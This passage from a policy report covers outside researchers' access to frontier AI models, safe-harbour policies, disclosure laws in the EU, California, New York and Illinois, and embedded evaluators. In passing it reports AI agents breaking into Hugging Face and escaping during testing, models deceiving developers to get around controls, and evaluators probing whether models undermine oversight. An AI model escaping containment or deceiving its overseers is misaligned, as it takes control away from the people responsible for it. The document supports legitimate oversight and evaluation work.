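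The main difficulty is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their plans in advance, so that companies can compare suspicious activity with those plans. Companies could also let universities or non-profit groups authorise accounts and take responsibility for misuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends granting immunity only to researchers who show that they followed conditions such as reporting flaws responsibly and not taking sensitive information. Companies could promise this immunity by contract without waiting for a law.

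Computer security provides the precedent. Software companies once threatened researchers who found security flaws in their products, but many now invite reports and pay for them. The talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* mentions that Google alone paid such researchers $12 million in one year. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the anti-hacking law for good-faith security research.

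That policy may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for racist advice, because such advice is a flaw but not a way to break into a computer. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the security company HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy also restrains only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

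The same AI flaw can affect several companies. Longpre et al. (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, note that prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. They want a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A researcher protected by only one company's safe harbour would take a risk by testing other companies' models for the same flaw.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal:

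- **OpenAI** has gone furthest. AI Snake Oil's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* reports that it extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal. In 2024, OpenAI promised protection for research on model issues that followed its policy. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) also began a public bug bounty for safety problems that aren't security flaws, but a reward for reports is not a promise to leave accounts open.
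- **Anthropic** has a safe harbour for security research. Its policy covers tests whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability, and expects researchers to do no more than is needed to prove that it exists. This suits a hole in a website better than a study of how often a model deceives people.
- **Cohere** allowed deliberate attacks on its interface if researchers reported what they found, but made no explicit legal promise.

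Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concluded that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection, though it relied on the 2024 review of their policies. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to waive some restrictive terms, and to support researchers if someone else sues over authorised work. HackerOne's announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers don't have to adopt the standard.

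A safe harbour is inexpensive and reveals no trade secrets, so companies have little excuse for refusing one with sensible conditions. But it mainly protects research that people can already do with an ordinary account, and it does not give researchers access to weights, training data or logs.

### Designing an access programme

Limiting deeper access to universities would make identities easier to check but exclude many journalists and advocacy groups. Limiting it to established AI safety researchers would leave out a linguist who could test a model in Yoruba. A better rule would match the checks on applicants to the risk of the access they want. Almost any competent researcher could receive credits for ordinary use, while someone who wants a base model with no safeguards would need a secure workplace and a specific plan.

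Whoever selects the researchers influences what they study. A company can favour projects that suit its priorities or are unlikely to embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues report a "strong impression" that applicants who knew OpenAI employees had a better chance of getting into its programmes. This is weak evidence of favouritism, since applicants rarely know why a company rejected them. But OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before release were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain, and it later recruited more widely.

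Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API", a special interface with five features beyond ordinary sampling:

- facts about the model, including its version, size, fine-tuning and pretraining data
- token probabilities and control over how the model chooses among tokens
- stable versions that remain available after newer models come out
- fine-tuning, with an explanation of the method
- families of related models

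Some of these features carry risks. For example, Harrington and Vermeulen cite research showing that outsiders can reconstruct a model's final layer from its token probabilities, though nobody had recovered deeper layers. A company could reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries or giving the full probabilities only to vetted researchers.

Harrington and Vermeulen also warn that a company might use a slightly different model for the research interface than for the public product. Researchers studying the safety of a released product should therefore test the public version too. Companies can adapt their interfaces when they want to. For a public testing event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, several companies supplied models with high usage limits and did not ban people for forbidden prompts. The organisers kept the work on secure laptops and set up a process for reporting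 flaws.

Researchers also need the right to publish unfavorable findings. In terms quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities and asks only to coordinate the timing. Coordination is reasonable when publication would help attackers, but an indefinite delay amounts to a veto. Security researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish even if the company hasn't fixed the flaw. AI researchers could do the same, with exceptions for details that would remain dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon.

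A company that funds research can influence it without ever asking for changes, because a researcher who depends on free credits may hesitate to publish something that could endanger the next grant. Companies could reduce this pressure by giving the credits to an independent body, which would distribute them without telling the company which researchers had criticised it.

RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that companies and researchers agree on common names for levels of access, and that security concerns not prevent safety-critical tests. Common levels would let a university prepare one secure room and one set of rules for several companies.

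### Three ways to run it

Company programmes mostly make ordinary access cheaper. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes open to academics in September 2026, including two from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. Five of those six gave researchers credits or accounts, and the sixth gave verified life-science organisations specialised access. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced 10,000 free or discounted accounts for scientific research groups. These programmes can help a chemist use Claude, and some can help a safety researcher pay for tests, but they do little for someone who needs to see training data.

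Harrington and Vermeulen propose that an independent body choose the researchers and authorise their access to models, data and documents. It could be an existing public institution, such as the US National Science Foundation or the EU's AI Office, or a body that the industry funds. They also discuss an earlier proposal for a review board that would only advise developers. Such a board is easier to set up but leaves the final decision with the developer.

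They thought a law might be necessary, partly because the British government's AI Safety Institute had struggled to get models before release. That example is now dated, because OpenAI and Anthropic have given British government testers non-public versions of their safeguards. But academics have much less bargaining power than a government, so the argument for giving them a legal right to access remains reasonable.

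Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for such a right. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), researchers apply to a national regulator for company data that would help them study risks to society. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can protect the data. The company can object only if it doesn't have the data or if providing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

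| | Company programmes | Mozilla Foundation report's proposal | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects researchers | The company | An independent body | A national regulator |
| What they receive | Mostly credits and accounts | Models, data and documents | Company data |
| Who can refuse | The company, for any reason | The independent body, if a law gives it the final say | The regulator; the company can object on two grounds |
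| Publication | Under the company's terms | Under rules agreed with researchers and companies | Researchers must publish their results free of charge |
| Who pays | The company subsidises use | Companies or public funds | The company supplies data, but researchers fund their own work |

Article 40 has been slow to work. The Act became law in 2022, but the detailed rules for Article 40(4) took effect only in October 2025. In early 2024, before those rules were in place, the non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics used Article 40(4) to ask Microsoft for data on how the public used its Copilot chatbot, according to Harrington and Vermeulen.

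Another part of Article 40 gives researchers access to data that is already public, and platforms have resisted even that. In October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. A legal right doesn't guarantee cooperation, but it lets a regulator punish a company that refuses. Researchers rejected by a voluntary programme usually have no such recourse.

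Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act would need changes to work for AI. It gives researchers data, but many AI researchers need to run experiments on a model. Its exception for confidential information could also exclude most training techniques, since developers regard nearly all of them as trade secrets. An AI version would need to let researchers use sensitive material on the developer's machines. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to judge developers' objections, because it is harder to tell whether an experiment could expose a training algorithm than to settle a dispute over social media posts.

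### When the university is the obstacle

Researchers can win access from a company and still be unable to use it. Lavinda applied for and won one such award, a workspace for 25 people at an unnamed US university, and studied what happened. The university told staff to contact its technology office before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked the office whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted scientific information. The office's system automatically created a ticket, but nobody had given a substantive answer after 18 days, or by the time Lavinda published the study.

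Lavinda uses "authorization gap" to mean the difference between receiving an award and having permission to use it. Of the ten programmes, nine stated who was eligible, but six didn't say how long access lasted, and seven didn't report whether recipients used their access or what they achieved. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements for universities but found only three, and reporting a result that contradicts the starting hypothesis makes the study more credible.

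The study is small, and its one university was chosen because Lavinda was already involved, so it can show that this problem occurs but not how often. Eighteen days is a short wait for a decision about contracts and student data, and the silence doesn't prove that the university was doing nothing. The review of the programmes relied on two AI-assisted readings of their public terms, and the readings often disagreed on harder questions. By those readings, eight or nine of the ten programmes had no clear path from award to use, but that count includes programmes whose terms were merely unclear.

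The remedies are inexpensive enough to be worth trying anyway. Lavinda suggests that programmes record how many recipients start using their access, how long that takes, and whether they still use it after, say, 90 days. Universities could publish who decides on outside awards, what evidence they need and when applicants can expect an answer. The University of Maryland already lists the ways its staff can get access to Claude, including those it does not support centrally.

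## What disclosure laws require

A company that runs its own access programme decides what outsiders learn, but lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have limited that discretion for the largest developers. Only the EU's AI Act requires a frontier developer to document in detail how it built a model. Most of that documentation goes to regulators, and only if they ask for it. The three American laws mainly require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk. The table gives each law's terms as of December 2026.

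| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California | Same as California |
| Techniques | Architecture, size, data, training methods, compute, energy | None | None | None |
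| Safety practices | Risk assessment and mitigation above 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk framework, test summaries, incidents | Much the same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly audit |
| Who is told | Regulators on request; business customers; the public, for a data summary | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | The public; the Department of Financial Services | The public; the emergency agency and attorney general |
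| When | Data summary at release | At or before release; incidents within 15 days | At or before release; incidents within 72 hours | At or before release; incidents within 72 hours |
| Redactions | Regulators keep files confidential; the summary can protect trade secrets | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Similar to California | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
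| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to many more developers than the American laws. The European Commission's guideline covers models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run at that threshold costs about $140,000.

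Article 53 requires these developers to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the training methods. It must also include where the data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and how much compute and energy the training used. Anthropic and OpenAI left most facts of this kind out of the system cards for Claude 4 and o3.

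The public doesn't see this documentation. According to the European Commission, developers supply it to the AI Office, which enforces these rules, and to national authorities when they ask. Companies that build products on the model also receive documentation, but the list of required items in Annex XII is shorter and omits compute. Developers of free open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*.

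Most large developers show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that the first signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, and that Meta refused. The transparency chapter contains a documentation form that breaks the legal list into separate questions and marks whether each answer is for the AI Office, national authorities or business customers. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must find their own way to meet them.

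Developers must summarize their training data on the Commission's template, and this summary is the only document about techniques that everyone can read. According to PYMNTS, its main parts cover the model's identity, the kinds of data used, the size of the datasets and the data sources. Developers list public datasets, private datasets such as licensed archives, and the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much data came from each. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The summary covers pretraining and post-training, including fine-tuning.

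The summary is intended mainly for copyright holders. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it will help them judge what kinds of content a developer used and whether the developer respected the conditions for copying text and data. For example, a photographer who thinks a company trained on her pictures may find the source listed if she posted them on a large image-hosting site, but she will probably learn nothing if she posted them only on her own small website.

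The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the data, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. She would have to prove that in a national court. The Law Society also raises the developers' main objection, that publishing sources in Europe may expose them to lawsuits elsewhere.

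Critics say the template requires too little disclosure. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own template, wrote in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had adopted the think tank's data categories but replaced exact sizes with broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer would report the same range for a model trained on 2 billion tokens as for one trained on 9 trillion, which is 4,500 times as much data. Protecting trade secrets can justify reporting a range, but hardly one this wide.

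The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It says it prefers to start with technical discussions. If those fail, it can demand information, request access to a model for its own tests, order a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines or have a model withdrawn from the market. It has few people to do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 staff in the evaluation unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

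### Anthropic's proposal and California's laws

American lawmakers chose a narrower kind of disclosure that at least some developers had asked for. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed rules that a state, a country or an international body could adopt. They would apply only to the largest developers, perhaps those with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Each developer would have to publish its plan for assessing and reducing severe risks, certify that it was following the plan, and publish a system card with its test results. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who reported it.

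Anthropic argued that rigid government standards are a poor fit because test methods go out of date within months. It also wanted a law because companies could otherwise withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful. The second argument is strong, given how often companies have stopped disclosing things. But Anthropic also wrote that its proposal could help set a baseline for how responsible laboratories train their models, and the proposal doesn't require them to disclose any facts about training.

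SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September, has much the same design. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside testing and the security of unreleased weights. With each new frontier model, a developer must also publish a report, which can be a system card, listing its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. A developer could publish all of this without revealing any techniques.

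Some information goes only to the state. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Both these summaries and reports of individual incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an aggregated, anonymized account of incidents each year.

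The definition of an incident is narrow. A developer must report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it must report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report to California even if its model had crossed the compute threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv.

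Opinions of SB 53 depend on what people compare it with. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The burden on smaller companies is light. A frontier developer with revenue under $500 million has to publish a page of basic facts and report serious incidents, but does not have to write a framework.

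California's requirements about techniques are in a different law, AB 2013, which xAI is challenging in court. It applies to generative AI systems of any size that Californians can use. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data that includes its sources or owners, roughly how many data points it has, whether any of it is copyrighted or licensed, how and why they cleaned it, and whether they used synthetic data. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so anyone enforcing it has to rely on more general laws.

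### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature approved a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

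Hochul signed the amended law in March 2026. It drops the ban and closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Some safety advocates thought the changes weakened the law considerably, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended law, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that both saw an advantage in two large states having similar rules.

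The amendments created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and they let the department write detailed rules under it. California has no equivalent. Those rules might eventually require more precise reports than the statute does, but the law doesn't take effect until January 2027, and nothing in it indicates that the rules would cover techniques.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the only one of the three state laws to require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of SB 53 and adds that a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result. Auditors may see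 all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid copies.

The audit tests whether the developer did what its framework and the law require. It doesn't have to cover the training data or the compute figure, though an auditor would need the compute figure to determine whether the law covered a particular model. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report and sends the same version to the state. Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted copy. The Illinois Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, but it doesn't give the state a right to obtain them.

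Illinois also requires large developers to file a yearly statement, starting in January 2027, of who they are, where their offices are and who owns them. The statement will help officials find a company, but it doesn't cover the company's models. Developers also share the cost of administering the law.

Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that trade groups warned about liability, standards and the effect on open-source work. The concern about standards is reasonable, because the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for AI safety. The open-source concern is weaker, because the audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

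The sponsors of these laws don't consider them sufficient. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked the laboratories to negotiate limits on the pace of development that third parties could verify. The sponsors expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

### The federal position

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to disclose how they build their models or manage risk. An executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary review of frontier models, but the government hasn't published the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers ask about training data and compute or only test what the models can do. The reviews may still teach officials a great deal, and companies may speak more freely in private. But a company can decline if it dislikes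 the questions, and outsiders can't check whether the reviews are thorough.

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or any of the competing bills. One of these, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A single violation that lasted 30 days could cost $7.5 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

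In October, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's bill, whose 10²⁵ threshold David Sacks criticised. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company said that passage was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

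The dispute over state laws is older than these bills. Skadden describes a White House order that favoured a "minimally burdensome" national policy and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with it. Supporters of an override say developers can't be expected to follow 50 sets of rules. Conflicting rules would be a serious problem, but so far the three frontier laws are nearly identical. California and Illinois also let developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard, if officials have approved one. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so the laws may already work as a national minimum.

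Replacing SB 53 would not reduce what people know about techniques, because it doesn't require developers to disclose any. But overriding AB 2013 would remove the only one of these American laws that requires developers to disclose information about how they built their models.

### One model under three sets of rules

The model used earlier to compare ways of disclosing techniques can also illustrate what the laws achieve in practice. Its developer had licensed a medical archive, filtered out work on pathogens, found a better training algorithm, bought reinforcement learning environments and sometimes scored the model's written reasoning. Suppose its training took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every threshold. Suppose also that the developer has $2 billion in revenue and releases the model in the EU, California and Illinois in June 2028, and that the laws have not changed by then.

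| Fact | EU, public summary | EU AI Office, on request | California, public | Illinois, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Yes | No | No |
| Medical archive | A description of the licensed data | Yes | In general terms, under AB 2013 | No |
| Pathogen filter | Probably not | Yes | Perhaps its purpose | Perhaps, as a safeguard |
| New algorithm | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Perhaps, in general terms | Yes | Perhaps, in general terms | No |
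| Scoring of written reasoning | No | Probably, as a training method | No | No |

A Chicago resident would learn from the Illinois documents what the model is for, which risks the developer tested and, later, whether an auditor thought the company had kept its promises. The European summary, which anyone can read on the developer's website, is a better source on the data. People in Paris or San Francisco can read the same documents. Americans would therefore learn more about techniques from the disclosures the EU requires than from those Illinois requires.

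None of these laws gives researchers anything extra, so an academic would get the same documents as the citizen, but she could do more with them. Comparing several developers' domain lists might show her which websites the whole industry relies on. If a developer's list included a site that hosts benchmark questions, she would have a reason to distrust the model's score on that benchmark, though she couldn't find out whether the developer had filtered those questions out.

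The laws differ most in what regulators would learn. The AI Office would know about the model before its release, because developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. It could then ask for the documentation and learn nearly everything in the table. California's Office of Emergency Services would receive summaries of the risks from the developer's internal use of the model, and Illinois would receive those summaries and a redacted audit. Neither state would have a right under these laws to the compute figure, even though that figure determines whether SB 53 and SB 315 apply.

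The developer would therefore not have to tell the public how much compute it used or whether it had scored the written reasoning, although publishing these facts would be very useful for policy and do little harm. The laws require more disclosure about data, even though this is more harmful to the company, because authors and publishers campaigned for it.

If the developer had needed only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the earlier version of the example, SB 53 and SB 315 would not apply. Californians would have only the AB 2013 summary, and Illinois residents would have no disclosures under state law. The EU's requirements would be the same.

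### What companies have filed

Compliance is clearest for the EU's training-data summaries, because anyone can look for them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an initial search of major providers found none. A wider search found four by 20 January 2026, almost six months after the duty began. They came from Hugging Face, a Swiss public initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The search was harder than it should have been because the AI Act doesn't require developers to publish the summaries in a single place.

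Small developers filed summaries of their training data before the richest companies in the field. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* concluded that well-funded laboratories could do it too, and criticised OpenAI, Google and xAI for publishing no summary on the template. The small developers' filings are a good answer to complaints about paperwork, but less of an answer to complaints about secrets, since a project that already publishes its data reveals nothing new by summarising it. However, Open Future pointed out in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that three major providers had released new models without adequate summaries after signing a Code that committed them to provide one.

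Companies seem to have published more summaries because enforcement was approaching. On 7 August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and estimated that 20 more, about a third of those due, were missing. The rise from four in January to 39 overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because more models had come out and the two searches differed, but an increase that large is hard to explain without the deadline.

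In July, Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* listed Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as still absent and attributed the gap mostly to timing. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That excuses older models but doesn't explain the absence of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest flagship that summer.

The Commission began to press companies on 24 August. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 received requests for information, a step before any formal investigation. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the recipients included developers that had not published the data template or had ignored informal questions about copyright. The Commission asked some makers of the most advanced models how they protect their weights from theft, what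 access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release.

Apart from those about the data summaries, the AI Office's known questions are about safety practices. Its requests are confidential, so it may also have asked about training methods or compute. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies to have their documentation ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, who may know of omissions that no outsider could detect.

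The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The legal basis is uncertain because the models were being tested when they got out, and the AI Act is mainly about models on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that legal experts were asking how far the EU's powers extend. If those powers cover only released models, the AI Office may be unable to demand the training history of an internal research model like the main one in the Hugging Face incident.

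California's laws have produced less information so far. The first summaries OpenAI and xAI published under AB 2013 were general, and the state's first public report on incidents isn't due until January 2027. New York and Illinois have no filings to judge yet.

### How disclosure goes wrong

Vague writing is the easiest way to comply without informing anyone. In Maynard's paraphrase, the usual sentence in a model card says that the developer used a mix of public information, licensed data and data its own teams generated. That is true of nearly every frontier model, so it doesn't help a reader tell one from another. SB 53 also leaves room for vagueness, because it sets the subjects that a framework must cover but lets the company decide how much to promise on each. It fines a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises to "consider" outside testing is less likely to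 be fined than one that promises three weeks of it.

Under the California and Illinois laws, developers can redact their disclosures without anyone's approval. They must describe the reason as far as secrecy allows and keep the full version for five years. If an Illinois auditor found that a company had skipped a required test, the company could redact the test's name on public safety grounds. Readers would know that a test was skipped but not whether it mattered, and the state would have only the same redacted version. Giving the attorney general the full report in confidence would let the state judge how serious the lapse was without exposing anything to competitors.

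Late filing is especially harmful in a field that changes this quickly. For the first year that the AI Act required companies to publish, the Commission could not fine them for failing to do so. A model released in September 2025 could be out of date by the time enforcement began, and a summary published then would be more useful as a historical record than as information for customers. The extra time allowed for older models causes the same problem.

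Fines may be too small to change this, at least in the United States. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

The most basic problem is that few of the disclosed facts get checked. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but SB 53 creates no inspectors to look for violations. The AI Office checks whether the data template is complete and can demand more information, but its 36-person evaluation unit can't reconstruct dozens of training sets. California's lawmakers seem to have noticed the problem. When the Department of Technology recommends new definitions of a frontier model, SB 53 directs it to aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify. Illinois's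 auditors will be the first outsiders whom an American frontier AI law requires developers to let in, but they will only check whether a company follows its framework and won't compare its training data with the summary it published.

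## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company for weeks or months, usually on its premises and equipment, with access to internal systems, records and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily began letting outside evaluators in during the autumn of 2026. Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors starting in 2028.

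Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that these tests miss models that a company uses only internally, as well as the monitoring and procedures around a model, on which much of the risk depends. For example, a pre-release test would not have covered the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

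*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. An embedded evaluator can do an audit, but can also spend months on a research question for which no standard exists. Some news reports call Apollo's current work at OpenAI an audit, but Apollo describes it as investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

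### What "access" leaves out

A company that announces "access" for evaluators can mean very different things, depending on what the evaluators can see, how long they have, who chooses and pays them, and what they may publish. A company can be generous about one of these and strict about the rest. For example, it could let evaluators read every training record for a year, which would teach them a great deal, but forbid them to publish any findings, so the public would learn nothing from their work.

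In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels, which set what evaluators see and how long they have. The table applies these levels to the developer, discussed in earlier sections, that filtered work on pathogens out of its training data. The last column is an inference from the access each level gives.

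| Level | Access to the model | Facts about training | What an evaluator could conclude about the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, written reasoning, checkpoints, versions without safety training | Excluded topics and sources, subjects covered in fine-tuning | Whether the model seems to lack the knowledge that the developer says it removed |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning | Same as AL1 | Whether a little extra training brings the knowledge back |
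| AL3 | Also internal activity, gradients and custom training methods | Detailed contents of the datasets, and how the developer selected and filtered them | Whether the filter worked as the developer claims, and what it missed |

AL2 requires no more disclosure about training data than AL1 because, as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had told evaluators more than AL1 requires. They also reported that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

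The levels are designed for testing dangerous capabilities, so they cover techniques unevenly. None lists training compute or the graders used in reinforcement learning. An evaluator with AL3 access could know the proportion of medical papers in the training data but not whether the developer had scored the model's written reasoning.

All three levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, which the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short visits make rare problems easy to miss. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 conversations, an evaluator who checks 300 random transcripts has a 26% chance of seeing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 transcripts. These figures assume a random sample, which an evaluator can't guarantee if the company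 picks the transcripts.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it calls for evaluators to have enough technical access to assess what they are studying. It also recommends giving them relevant information about the training process and data, internal test results and known vulnerabilities. How much access is enough remains largely open to negotiation, but the standard gives evaluators a common way to report the conditions they worked under.

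### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a different scale, which rates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the first of its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. This matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

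AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. Auditors would have to take less for granted at each level, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

The same statement about a technique would therefore rest on different evidence at each level. For example, an auditor might report that a developer never rewarded its model for hiding its reasoning. At AAL-1, this would mostly mean that the developer said so and the tests did not contradict it. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the statement with some training records. At AAL-3, the auditor would also test more of the assumptions behind those records, such as whether the logging system captured every training run. Only at AAL-4 could a reader be confident that the developer had not concealed or altered relevant records.

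An evaluator can have deep access and still offer little assurance. At AL3, a company could hand over datasets, graders and internal reports but leave out the embarrassing ones. The evaluator would know much more about how the company builds its models, but could not say whether what it received was complete.

### From pledges to contracts

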